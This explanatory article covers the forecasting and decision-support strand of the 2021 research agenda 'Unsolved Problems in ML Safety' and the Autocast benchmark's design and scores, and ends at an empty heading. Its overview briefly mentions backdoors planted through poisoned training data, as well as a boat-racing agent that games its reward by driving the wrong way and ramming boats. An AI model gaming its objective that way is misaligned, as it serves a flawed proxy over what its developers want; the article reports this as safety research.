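# Improved epistemics in the 2021 agenda "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

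## What did the 2021 agenda ask for under systemic safety?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a research agenda by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt on the safety of machine learning (ML), in which programs learn from data instead of following handwritten rules. Hendrycks and Steinhardt worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Carlini at Google and Schulman at the AI company OpenAI. They posted the paper on 28 September 2021 and revised it four times, the last time in June 2022. It contains twelve open problems in four areas. One of the problems is how to use ML to help political leaders and military commanders foresee events and make better decisions.

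"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines ML safety research broadly, so that it covers any ML work meant to help society gain more from using the technology. The paper pays particular attention to long-term risks and to the "long tail" of rare, extreme events. It selects problems that would get worse as ML systems became more capable, or that seemed likely to get harder during the decade. It also gives reasons to start immediately. Most of the decisions that determine a system's safety come early in its development; a report for the US Department of Defense put the share at about 75%. Safety methods for ordinary software do not work for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on learned numerical weights that few people can interpret. Competition also tempts firms and regulators to compromise on safety, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346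 people.

| Area | The authors' one-line description | Problems in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | "Create models that are resilient to adversaries, unusual situations, and Black Swan events" | Rare and extreme events; adversarial attacks |
| Monitoring | "Detect malicious use, monitor predictions, and discover unexpected model functionality" | Anomaly detection; representative outputs; hidden functionality |
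| Alignment | "Build models that represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values" | Value learning; translating values into action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences |
| Systemic safety | Apply ML to "broader risks to how ML systems are handled", with cyberattacks as the example | ML for cybersecurity; informed decision making |

The paper gives examples of problems in its first three areas. Robustness includes coping with a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, and with people who craft inputs to fool a model. Monitoring includes searching for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, for instance by poisoning its training data. Alignment concerns a system's objectives, and how to keep it from exploiting a flawed measure of what people want. In one game, an agent that was supposed to win a boat race ran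 up a high score by driving the wrong way and ramming other boats.

Researchers in these areas work on the model itself, while systemic safety research uses ML to improve the setting in which people build, run and govern ML systems. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that an ML system is more likely to fail, or to serve the wrong ends, if its surroundings are insecure or turbulent. They give cybersecurity and decision making as two examples, and suggest that auditing tools for regulators and ML that helps people cooperate might also belong. They acknowledge that technical fixes have limits and that policy and governance work will be integral to safe deployment, but they kept to empirical ML projects because they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers.

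### The name and the first presentation

The authors first called the fourth area "External Safety". The June 2022 version uses "Systemic Safety" in its main text, but two of the three tables in its appendix still have the old name. One of these is the table in which the authors gave informed decision making two points out of three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The problem is listed as "Informed Decision Making" in the tables, but the section that describes it is titled "Improved Epistemics and Decision Making". "Epistemics" here means how people and institutions form beliefs and weigh evidence.

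Many readers will have first met the agenda through a shorter preview, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote for the Berkeley AI Research lab's blog and the news site AIhub reposted on 26 October 2021. The preview covers only robustness, monitoring and alignment. Readers of the AIhub version would have learned that the full paper described "several more problems", but not that one of them was about forecasting. Because a preview has to leave something out, this omission alone is weak evidence of how the four authors ranked their areas.

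In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI alignment research, Hendrycks wrote that the paper was aimed at the ML research community, that its problems needed thousands of researchers, and that over a third of the field should work on safety. In a later post that he co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. That may be why the paper's case for better decision making relies on the familiar examples of wars and crises and leaves out human extinction.

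### Machine learning for cybersecurity

Weak cybersecurity can make ML systems less safe, and ML could strengthen attackers. ML systems run alongside ordinary software, so a flaw in that software can give an attacker control of an autonomous system. Some models may also be unsuitable for wide release, and their owners will need secure computers to keep them on. Hacking took specialised skill in 2021, but if someone could fine-tune a leading model to do it, many more people could hack, faster and on a larger scale. Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of this risk speculative and advised researchers to stick to techniques that are clearly defensive.

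For cybersecurity, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests that researchers could train models to detect intruders and impersonators, find vulnerabilities in code, recognise disguised malicious programs, and eventually write and apply patches. It proposes judging systems that predict the next phase of an attack by how early the warning comes (lead time), what share of warnings are right (precision), what share of attacks the system catches (recall), and how good an explanation comes with each alarm. ML researchers could start on this work with familiar methods, using a labelled dataset and a score to improve.

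### Forecasts and crucial considerations

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" introduced the decision-making problem more cautiously, as "a speculative approach" to improving governance and command and control, the arrangements through which commanders direct forces. But its introduction lists command and control centres among the high-stakes places that already use ML, along with hospitals and roads, and cites a 2021 exercise that NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, led with US Northern Command.

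"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that reliable ML systems will not bring safety if the institutions that steer them make bad decisions. Its precedent is nuclear weapons, which were reliable but became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. The paper names no incident, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the obvious candidate. Improving the weapons would not have removed this danger, because it came from what leaders believed about each other. The paper adds that the most pivotal decisions are made during crises, and that future crises may be similarly risky as states continue to weaponise ML. It therefore concludes that researchers should build tools to help decision-makers handle ML systems in uncertain, fast-moving situations.

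"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed two kinds of tool, one of which would forecast events. Many government and military decisions already rely on forecasts by people, who assign probabilities to geopolitical, epidemiological and industrial events months or years away. Forecasting well is hard for people because they have to combine scattered, unstructured information and keep updating as more arrives. The paper suggested that a machine might take in more information, work faster, stay nonpartisan and consider several perspectives at once, but it offered no experiments to support this.

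"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed a test in which a researcher gives the system only data that existed before a pivotal historical event and sees whether it predicts the event. The test depends on this restriction, because otherwise the system could look up the answer.

Forecasting can refine the estimate of a risk that somebody has already defined, but it doesn't help with risks nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also asked for advisory systems that identify questions worth asking and "crucial considerations", factors important enough to change a decision. Because a model can process large stores of historical data, it might suggest possibilities that a human adviser would need an extraordinary memory to think of. It could supply similar past cases and base rates, which are how often a type of event has happened before. Later versions might identify stakeholders,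 propose metrics, brainstorm options and point out trade-offs.

For example, a government might learn that a rival has put an autonomous weapons system on alert. A forecasting tool would estimate the chance of an exchange of fire within thirty days. An advisory tool would prompt officials to check whether the alert coincides with a yearly exercise, show how many earlier alerts of this type led to fighting, and flag that nobody has yet used the telephone line between the two defence ministries. Both are decision support, because a person still decides. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" expresses the hope that such systems would correct misperceptions and so make rash decisions and inadvertent escalation less likely.

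"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggested no test for the advisory tool, however. A good question can't be checked against an outcome, as a forecast eventually can, and if a leader acts on it and the crisis fades, little evidence remains that the question mattered. Anyone who took up this half of the proposal in 2021 would first have had to devise a way to measure success.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives two warnings about the forecasting tool. Officials may rely too much on an accurate system and follow it when it is wrong. On this point the paper cites James Hedlund's work on risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more chances once a safety measure protects them. Careless presentation of the data could also encourage the system's operators to take risks. A commander who would otherwise have held back may order a strike after reading that it has a 90% chance of drawing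 no retaliation.

### How to score a forecast

The work that followed relies on a few ideas about probability that the 2021 agenda mostly leaves unexplained. Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by weighing many kinds of evidence, such as news reports, precedents, and the incentives of the people involved. It differs from extending a data series, as when an economist projects next quarter's inflation from forty years of monthly figures. Judgmental forecasting can be used when no such series exists, for example to estimate whether two particular governments will sign a treaty by June.

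The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean of (*p* − *o*)² over all questions, where *p* is the probability the forecaster stated and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing can always score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. Brier's original version also adds the squared difference for the event not happening, which doubles every score, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same version.

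Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by being honest. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Hedging at 50% or exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25.

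A model is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. Hendrycks and colleagues explain this under monitoring with a weather example, in which it rains on 70% of the days for which a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain. They wanted calibrated models so that human overseers would know when to trust a system and when to override it, which bears directly on their worry that officials would rely too much on a forecasting tool. Models at the time were often overconfident. They thought it was harder still to keep a model calibrated on data unlike its training data, and a political crisis is likely to produce such data.

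Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose that 30 of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but cannot tell one case from another. A second forecaster gives 10% to 50 of the events, 5 of which happen, and 50% to the other 50, 25 of which happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she has a better score of 0.17 because she separated the unlikely events from the uncertain ones. This is why "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes forecasters as people scored on correctness as well as calibration.

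"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also describes conditional forecasts, such as a 60% chance of event A if B happens and 25% if it does not. A leader who can influence B learns more from that pair of numbers than from one overall probability. But the difference between the numbers does not prove that B causes A. A and B may instead share a cause, in which case bringing about B would not change the chance of A.

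Researchers usually judge a model's forecasts against the crowd forecast, which combines many people's forecasts on one question, often as a mean or median. Crowds are hard to beat, partly because of how averaging affects the Brier score, on which lower is better. The mean forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores, and it scores better whenever they disagree. Suppose one person says 50% and another says 90%, so their mean is 70%. If the event happens, their scores average 0.13, while the mean forecast scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.53, while the mean forecast scores 0.49. A model can therefore forecast better than a typical forecaster and still do worse than the crowd.

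These figures don't measure forecasting ability if the model had access to the outcome. Leakage is when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. It can come from the training text. A language model trained on histories of the Cold War answers a question about how the Cuban missile crisis ended from memory, without forecasting. Leakage can also come from a search tool that returns an article updated after the event, or from the wording of a question whose author knew what had happened. Autocast, the forecasting benchmark that Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others released in 2022, dealt with part of this by sorting news articles by date. Older events are harder to test fairly. A test on the missile crisis would need a model trained only on text from before October 1962.

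A test made up only of pivotal events would also give full marks to a system that predicts upheaval every time. A fair test has to include quiet months too, but the Brier score can distinguish poorly between forecasters on such a test. Suppose a war breaks out in one month out of 100. A forecaster who says 2% every month scores exactly 0.01, and so does one who says 0% every month, though only the first gave a government any reason to prepare. The two forecasters illustrate the difference between getting a yes-or-no prediction right and being exposed to its consequences, which is the subject of a 2013 paper by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock in the 2021 agenda's reference list. A logarithmic score does separate them, because its penalty grows without limit as the stated chance of an event that then happens approaches zero.

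## Why would better forecasts and decisions make AI safer?

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that machine learning can give leaders better forecasts and advice, which help them judge crises correctly and make fewer rash decisions. This, in turn, would help the world handle AI more safely. They only sketched the argument and did not examine how reliably each step leads to the next.

A forecast can improve a leader's judgement only if it is more accurate than what the leader's own staff provide, bears on the decision, and arrives in time. The leader must also give it the right weight. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found room for improvement in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident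 and especially prone to false positives, or accepting claims that turn out to be wrong, such as mistaking a routine exercise for preparations to attack. Friedman concluded that these flaws appear to be tractable. His data cover stated judgements rather than decisions, however, and a president with better probabilities may still make the same decision.

Better judgement prevents rash decisions only when misjudgement causes them. It could keep two governments from stumbling into a war neither wants, but a good forecast also helps a leader who wants a war and correctly foresees that nobody will intervene. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how many conflicts start by mistake, which "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not estimate.

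The final step connects crises to AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) develop the argument most fully in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They reason that conflict between great powers drives countries to search for devastating new weapons, including AI weapons, so whatever makes conflict less likely also makes those weapons less likely. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a companion post that Hendrycks co-wrote the same year, describes a route that doesn't involve war. A developer may deploy a system hastily because it believes its rivals are further ahead than they are. A good forecast of the rivals' progress would remove the reason for haste. This is the most direct path from forecasting to AI safety because the mistaken belief is about AI.

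A sceptic could object that the argument needs all three steps to hold. If each independently had a 70% chance of holding, the whole argument would have about a one-in-three chance (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

### Direct and diffuse effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather judge a safety project by which contributing factors it improves than demand a direct causal path from the project to a disaster. They draw on hazard analysis, the study of how accidents happen in chemical plants, aircraft and other dangerous systems. Older methods look for a root cause that starts a chain of events ending in failure, but modern systems have feedback loops and many interacting causes, so looking only for direct paths leaves out much of what matters. The factors they list include safety culture, the resources of safety teams, competitive pressure and "leadership epistemics", meaning how aware, prudent and wise an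 organisation's leaders are. Competitive pressure, for example, contributed indirectly to the 737 MAX crashes.

Hendrycks and colleagues express risk as Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs loosely represent interaction. A chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), move away from towns (exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In AI safety, alignment reduces the hazard that the model itself poses, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three. In an appendix to the 2021 agenda, they had already indicated that they expected informed decision making to help with risks to organisations and to society, but not with the failure of an individual ML system.

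This is a fair account of how accidents happen, but it makes the strand hard to compare with anything else, because almost any improvement in public life, including better schools, might make leaders wiser. To make such claims more rigorous, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire on which researchers name the direct effects of their work, its diffuse effects and a future scenario in which it would matter. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Autocast benchmark, includes a completed sheet. It lists better decision making and collective intelligence as diffuse effects, which would lower the risk of a conflict that speeds up the weaponisation of AI. In its scenario, forecasts help political leaders avoid moments that could start a large war. The sheet gives no estimate of how much forecasting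 would change these factors.

Zou and colleagues listed "eroded epistemics" under direct effects. It is one of eight speculative hazards and failure modes that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, and it means that people become less rational because of widespread misinformation or highly persuasive AI systems. Governments and political parties already use technology to spread their beliefs. Strong AI might tailor disinformation to each person and write arguments that inflame crowds, until people can no longer agree on basic facts or make decisions together. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that ML for improving epistemics can counteract this directly, but they don't explain how. A leader with an independent, calibrated estimate might see through a persuasive falsehood, but voters who believe it would gain nothing from a tool that only the leader uses, so "direct" seems to overstate the effect.

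Hendrycks and Mazeika give a stronger historical example, the Cuban Missile Crisis, which they name as one of the situations that brought the world closest to catastrophe. In such moments leaders have little foresight, passions run high, and people make decisions quickly, perhaps on gut reactions. But the crisis also shows the limits of a forecasting tool. In October 1962 American officials did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear warheads, short-range weapons for use against an invading army. A forecast would have helped only if somebody had thought to ask about them. An advisory system might have prompted officials to ask, but its data probably would not have shown that the warheads were there.

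### The 2022 ratings

The paper and the companion post rate each research problem from one to three for importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness (how little work the problem receives for its value) and tractability (how much progress more resources would produce). Their ratings match for the four problems below, and the reasons come from the post. Cooperative AI is research on systems that cooperate well with people and with each other.

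| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML for improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 | Useful for developing and deploying AI, but "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own"; few people care about expert forecasting, let alone ML for it; an application of ML, but fairly far beyond the models of the time |
| ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | Keeps powerful systems from reckless actors, who might however build their own; security researchers lack computing power; needs no new fundamental research |
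| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | The part of systemic safety that bears most closely on existential risk; few researchers; meaningful experiments with several interacting agents are very difficult |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Safe superintelligence requires high reliability; many researchers already work on it; progress is slow, but there are problems ready to start on |

Improved epistemics gets two points for importance, a rating that assumes the problem is solved. By this rating, solving adversarial robustness would remove more risk than even a system that forecast geopolitical events better than any human. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's table of twelve problems, only improved epistemics and cyberdefence score below three for importance.

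The advantage of improved epistemics over robustness was that hardly anyone was working on it. Its neglectedness score had also risen since 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave it two. On their scale, two meant that a problem received some attention at leading ML conferences or that related problems were well studied, and three meant that few related papers consistently appeared at those conferences. Hendrycks and colleagues call the scores rough estimates and give no rule for combining them. But cyberdefence scores the same as epistemics on importance and neglectedness and higher on tractability, so a researcher choosing between these two applied problems in systemic safety by score would have picked cyberdefence.

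### Capability externalities

Safety work has a capability externality when it also makes AI systems more capable in general. For example, a researcher might raise a model's score on a safety test with a method that changes little else, or with one that also makes the model better at reasoning, planning and most other tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika see both benefit and risk in the general gain, since a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They add that many other people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers should aim for gains that would not have happened anyway.

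Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Models that classify photographs more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. A new method therefore improves the balance between safety and capabilities only if it detects more anomalies than a model of that accuracy would by default. They advise researchers to measure both the safety score and an indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on the image collection ImageNet.

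Improving forecasting seems hard to do without also advancing general AI capabilities. To estimate whether two governments will sign a treaty, a system has to find relevant news, judge which reports to trust and reason about what each side wants. An automated analyst or researcher would need many of the same abilities. Both 2022 texts call the area "tentative" for this reason and say it would be less fruitful if these externalities proved difficult to avoid. Zou and colleagues went further and advised safety researchers to stop working on the problem in that event. They quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that prediction is the essence of intelligence.

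In the companion post, Hendrycks and his co-author replied that forecasting ability and IQ are not strongly related, and that even smart people seem to find it hard to become exceptional forecasters. If forecasting is a narrow skill, researchers might improve it in a machine without improving much else. Zou and colleagues made the same argument in their x-risk sheet, but conceded in its closing notes that IQ predicts forecasting ability, though "not overwhelmingly so". They cited a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others, and added that the correlation is especially weak at the extremes and that people can partly learn the skill.

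The evidence about IQ is weaker than it looks. People who volunteer for forecasting tournaments probably do better than average on intelligence tests, and in a group whose test scores vary little, those scores can't predict much. If the correlation between test scores and forecasting accuracy were 0.5 in the whole population, and the volunteers' scores spread only 60% as widely, the correlation among the volunteers would be about 0.33. More importantly, a comparison between people is weak evidence about models. The adults in a tournament can all read a newspaper and follow an argument, whereas a small language model may be unable to do either. Zou and colleagues found that their larger models forecast better, and larger models are usually better at many other things too.

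Zou and colleagues had a better defence, which concerned method. Engineers can build a better forecasting system around a language model without changing the model or its general abilities, for instance by adding a search through dated news. But a search tool that finds the right evidence for a forecast will also find evidence for other kinds of research. On their sheet, Zou and colleagues ticked the box for work that facilitates general goals, which include prediction, planning and models accessing the internet. They explained that forecasting research does contribute to general prediction and planning, but that they expected it to improve the predictions most relevant to existential risk.

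The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, makes the separation harder still. Elsewhere in the companion post, Hendrycks and his co-author warn researchers who study calibration not to rely mainly on this score, because it tracks general capability much more closely than pure measures of calibration do. The two forecasters in the previous section were both perfectly calibrated, and the second scored better only because she knew more about the world. Adjusting a fixed model's probabilities until they match the frequency of events adds no such knowledge, but it also falls well short of producing the superhuman forecaster that the authors hoped for.

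### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events, argues in *Antifragile* (2012) that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more vulnerable to such events. Hendrycks and his co-author list this among the criticisms of research on improved epistemics but do not answer it. If Taleb is right, a forecasting tool could raise the risk of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent.

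Part of the objection is that forecasts of rare events are hard to test. Zou and colleagues cite the 2013 paper by Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote that nobody had designed a tournament that could assess probabilities below 1%. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%. A century without the disaster has a probability of 37% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so it would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5.

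A yes-or-no question also leaves out how large the event is. "Will an epidemic kill more than 10,000 people?" has the same answer whether the toll is 11,000 or 20 million. A forecaster who answers 99 such questions correctly and misses the one about the worst epidemic will have an excellent score, but a government that relied on her will have suffered nearly all of the losses.

The objection also concerns how people respond to forecasts. Leaders who want a reliable forecast before they act may wait until it is too late, which Zou and colleagues call the delay fallacy. They may also treat a 3% chance as no chance, or a forecast may increase their confidence more than their knowledge. Taleb would rather reduce exposure to a danger than estimate its probability. For example, a government that keeps its autonomous weapons off alert has less need to know how often they would misfire.

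The dispute sharpened in 2022, when Taleb and his co-authors attacked Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", people who forecast unusually well. They called it a masquerade that claimed to produce "survival functions for tail assessments via sports-like tournaments". A survival function gives the probability that a loss will exceed any given size, which is what someone preparing for extreme events needs. In their reply, *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) deny that this was ever the aim and regard better short-run probabilities and contingency planning for systemic risks as complementary. Since Tetlock co-wrote the 2013 paper with Taleb, the two sides seem to disagree more about what the superforecasting programme claimed than about what tournaments can measure.

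The reply is a good defense of work on epistemics once a crisis has begun. Leaders then face near-term questions with moderate probabilities, such as whether a rival's ships will turn back at a blockade or whether its exercise will end by Friday. Zou and colleagues note that forecasters have proved useful for probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%. The reply offers less support for the hope that a machine could warn of a war that nobody expects. And although the two tasks are complementary, a government with impressive short-run forecasts may still neglect its contingency plans.

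Zou and colleagues' conclusion favours the advisory half of the 2021 proposal. They judged it far more valuable to raise a danger that everyone implicitly gives a one-in-ten-million chance, when the true chance may be one in ten, than to refine a familiar estimate by a few percentage points. The logarithmic score supports this judgement. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who moves there from one in ten million gains about 1.9 bits on average, while one who moves from 30% to a true 33% gains about 0.003 bits, some 600 times less. But the comparison assumes that the neglected danger is real, and most of the possibilities that leaders ignore deserve to be ignored. An advisory system that raised a hundred false concerns for every genuine one would use up officials' attention when they had least to spare.

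## What was built first, and what became of it?

Autocast was the first product of the epistemics strand. Zou and colleagues published it in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main ML conferences, in the track for datasets and benchmarks. Hendrycks and Steinhardt, two of the 2021 agenda's four authors, worked on it with eight others, most of them at Berkeley. Zou and colleagues rated tools that point out neglected dangers above tools that refine a probability, yet Autocast tests only the second kind. Somebody had already thought to ask each of its questions, and a program can check each answer once the event is over.

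Judgmental forecasting depends on scarce experts, so governments and companies get good forecasts on only a few questions. A machine could cover many more, and it could also practise on past events without hindsight. People today can't fairly estimate how likely the collapse of the Soviet Union looked in 1980, because they know it happened, but a model that had read nothing written after 1980 could. The 2021 agenda had proposed this test for pivotal historical events. Zou and colleagues, who call it retrodiction, applied it to the recent past, for which well-posed questions and records of human forecasts already existed.

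### The questions and the news

Autocast contains 6,707 questions from the public forecasting tournaments Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Participants start forecasting on a given day and revise their forecasts until the question closes. Some questions are true or false, some are multiple choice, and others ask for a number or a date. One asks whether Tesla would demonstrate a fully autonomous car before the end of 2021 (it did not), and another asks how many seats on the US Supreme Court would fall vacant that year (none). Politics accounts for 31% of the questions. Social issues, science and technology, and the economy account for about a fifth each.

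An earlier dataset, ForecastQA, used questions written by crowdworkers with no forecasting experience. Zou and colleagues found many of the questions nonsensical or ambiguous, such as "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" The people who supplied ForecastQA's human baseline also answered after the events, while Autocast's crowd forecasts were made before the outcomes.

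Zou and colleagues put every question that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 into the training set and later ones into the test set. ML researchers usually split their data at random, but that would have let a model learn about the future from the wording of its training questions. For example, a model trained on "Will President Biden pass the stimulus?" could largely infer the answer to a test question about whether Trump will win the 2020 election. They also supplied more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date, so that a search for evidence on a question returns nothing published after the question closed. Their best systems were built on Google's T5, a language model trained on text written before 2020.

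Just over half of the questions, 3,722, had resolved by the time of release, and only 907 of those fell after the cut-off. For each true/false question the team added a negated version with the opposite answer, which made the two answers equally common and raised the test set to 1,292. Zou and colleagues suggest also training on the unresolved questions, some of which concern events decades away, using the crowd's forecast in place of the unknown answer. They warn that a crowd forecast made after 11 May 2021 would bring later knowledge into the training set. They did not use any unresolved questions for their own models.

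These precautions work only while the model is older than the test questions, so Autocast could serve as a clean test for only a few years. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes a successor that avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers are unknown when the model submits its forecast.

### The models and their scores

Zou and colleagues first tested two models without access to the news: UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model with no training on forecasts, and T5, which they trained on the Autocast training questions. They then built two retrieval models, which search the news before answering. The static model reads the ten most relevant articles from the whole period alongside the question and gives one answer. The temporal model takes the most relevant article from each day and revises its forecast daily, as a human participant would. It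 was trained to predict the average of the crowd's forecast on each day and the eventual outcome. Zou and colleagues reasoned that crowds change their forecasts for reasons, so a model could learn from those changes how much weight to give a piece of news.

The table gives the results for the largest version of each model. Numerical error is the distance between the forecast and the answer on a scale from 0 to 100, so lower is better. UnifiedQA had no training on numerical questions, and its error on them is that of random guessing.

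| System | True/false accuracy (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Numerical error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 | 18.8 |
| UnifiedQA-v2, no news | 54.9 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 22.8 |
| T5, no news | 60.0 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 32.5 |
| Static retrieval model | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 | 40.6 |
| Temporal retrieval model | 62.9 | 36.9 | 19.5 | 40.1 |
| Crowd forecast | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 | 82.5 |

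The combined score adds the two accuracies, subtracts the numerical error and halves the result, so a perfect forecaster scores (100 + 100 − 0) / 2 = 100. The static model scores (65.4 + 35.8 − 19.9) / 2, or about 40.6, and the crowd scores (92.4 + 81.0 − 8.5) / 2, or about 82.5. Random guessing scores 18.8, so the static model is about a third of the way from chance to the crowd.

The ranking of the two retrieval models means little because the gap between them is within the margin of error. The test set has about 390 distinct true/false questions, not counting negated copies, so an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. The gap between either model and the crowd is much larger than that margin.

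T5 scored 60% on true/false questions without any news. It cannot have read about the events, so it probably learned how tournament questions tend to turn out, for example that dramatic changes rarely happen before the deadline. Making T5 larger did not help. Its combined scores at 0.2, 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters (the learned numerical weights) were 32.4, 33.7 and 32.5, while the static model's scores at the same sizes were 33.5, 37.4 and 40.6. Among the models trained on Autocast questions, larger size consistently improved scores only for those given articles to read. Zou and colleagues concluded that the larger models were better at extracting relevant information from the articles, which is in some tension with their hope that forecasting is a narrow skill.

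All these scores are out of date. The largest forecasting model had 4.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022. The team had used a much larger model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, to write the negated questions.

### Calibration and IntervalQA

The headline scores count only whether an answer was right. A model that puts 51% on the correct answer gets the same credit as one that puts 99% on it, although the 2021 agenda called for calibrated forecasts that officials could weigh. Zou and colleagues report calibration in an appendix, where they sorted the forecasts on true/false and multiple-choice questions into groups of 50 and compared the stated probabilities in each group with how often the answers were right. The calibration error was 40% for the largest static model, 17% for the temporal models and 8% for the crowd.

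An error of 40% is large enough to make a forecast worse than no forecast. Suppose a model is right on 65% of true/false questions but always claims to be 95% sure. Its Brier score is 0.65 × 0.05² + 0.35 × 0.95² ≈ 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If the model gave the same answers at 65% confidence, it would score about 0.23.

The temporal model was no more accurate than the static one but much better calibrated. Zou and colleagues attribute the better calibration to training on crowd forecasts, which would have taught the model to be less confident when people were less confident. This is plausible, but the two models also differed in architecture and in how they received the news, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

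Numerical questions were also difficult, because an answer might be 3 or 3 million and Autocast had fewer than a thousand such questions for training. The team therefore compiled a second dataset, IntervalQA, with about 32,000 training questions and 6,000 test questions from trivia quizzes, school mathematics and exams, none of them about the future. The model has to give an estimate and a set of ranges at confidence levels from 50% to 95%. A calibrated model's 80% ranges contain the right answer 80% of the time. The scoring groups questions by the size of the answer, so that a model can't make up for poor ranges on large numbers with good ones on small numbers. The typical gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 19.1 percentage points for the smallest model to 13.5 for the largest, and the median width of the ranges shrank from about 2,070 to about 305.

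IntervalQA tests whether a model knows the limits of its own knowledge. Forecasters need this skill, but they also have to judge how uncertain future events are, which trivia questions don't test.

### The crowd as a yardstick

The crowd's 92% comes from the last combined forecast before each question closed. Metaculus combines forecasts with a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and Good Judgment Open takes the median of the most recent 40%. Both reflect the latest opinions of people who may have followed a question for months.

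By then, much of the uncertainty had often gone. One question of this type was whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile with a range of at least 10,000 km before 1 January 2023. In March 2022 a forecaster would have had to judge North Korea's engineering and intentions, but by 30 December she would have needed to do little more than check the news. Zou and colleagues found that on questions open for at least two months, both the crowd and their models became steadily more accurate up to the resolution date.

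The 92% therefore measures what a group of attentive people could work out from everything known just before a question closed, not how well people foresee events months ahead or how well any one person forecasts. It is a reasonable target for a model with access to the news up to the same date. It also makes the 65% look worse, since the models did badly even though the answer was often nearly public by then. But part of the gap arose because the models had not read the latest news, so a better search could have narrowed it without making them any better at foreseeing events.

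In September 2022 the team opened a prize competition, and a critic on its forum objected that many of the questions amounted to looking up a historical fact a day or two before they closed. The organisers, posting as Autocast (2022), in *Forecasting*, called the point important but replied that many questions stay uncertain to the end. Their examples included a Metaculus question on when Elizabeth II would cease to be queen, which had resolved unexpectedly that month.

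The critic had also noticed that a question's closing date could give away its answer. If a question asked whether something would happen by December but closed in March, the most likely reason was that it had happened. The organisers agreed that this gave some signal on true/false questions but thought it was probably not enough for a high score. The critic suggested testing models on random dates while a question was open. The organisers liked the suggestion, said it would make the competition much harder, and left it for possible future rounds.

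### What the benchmark was supposed to do for safety

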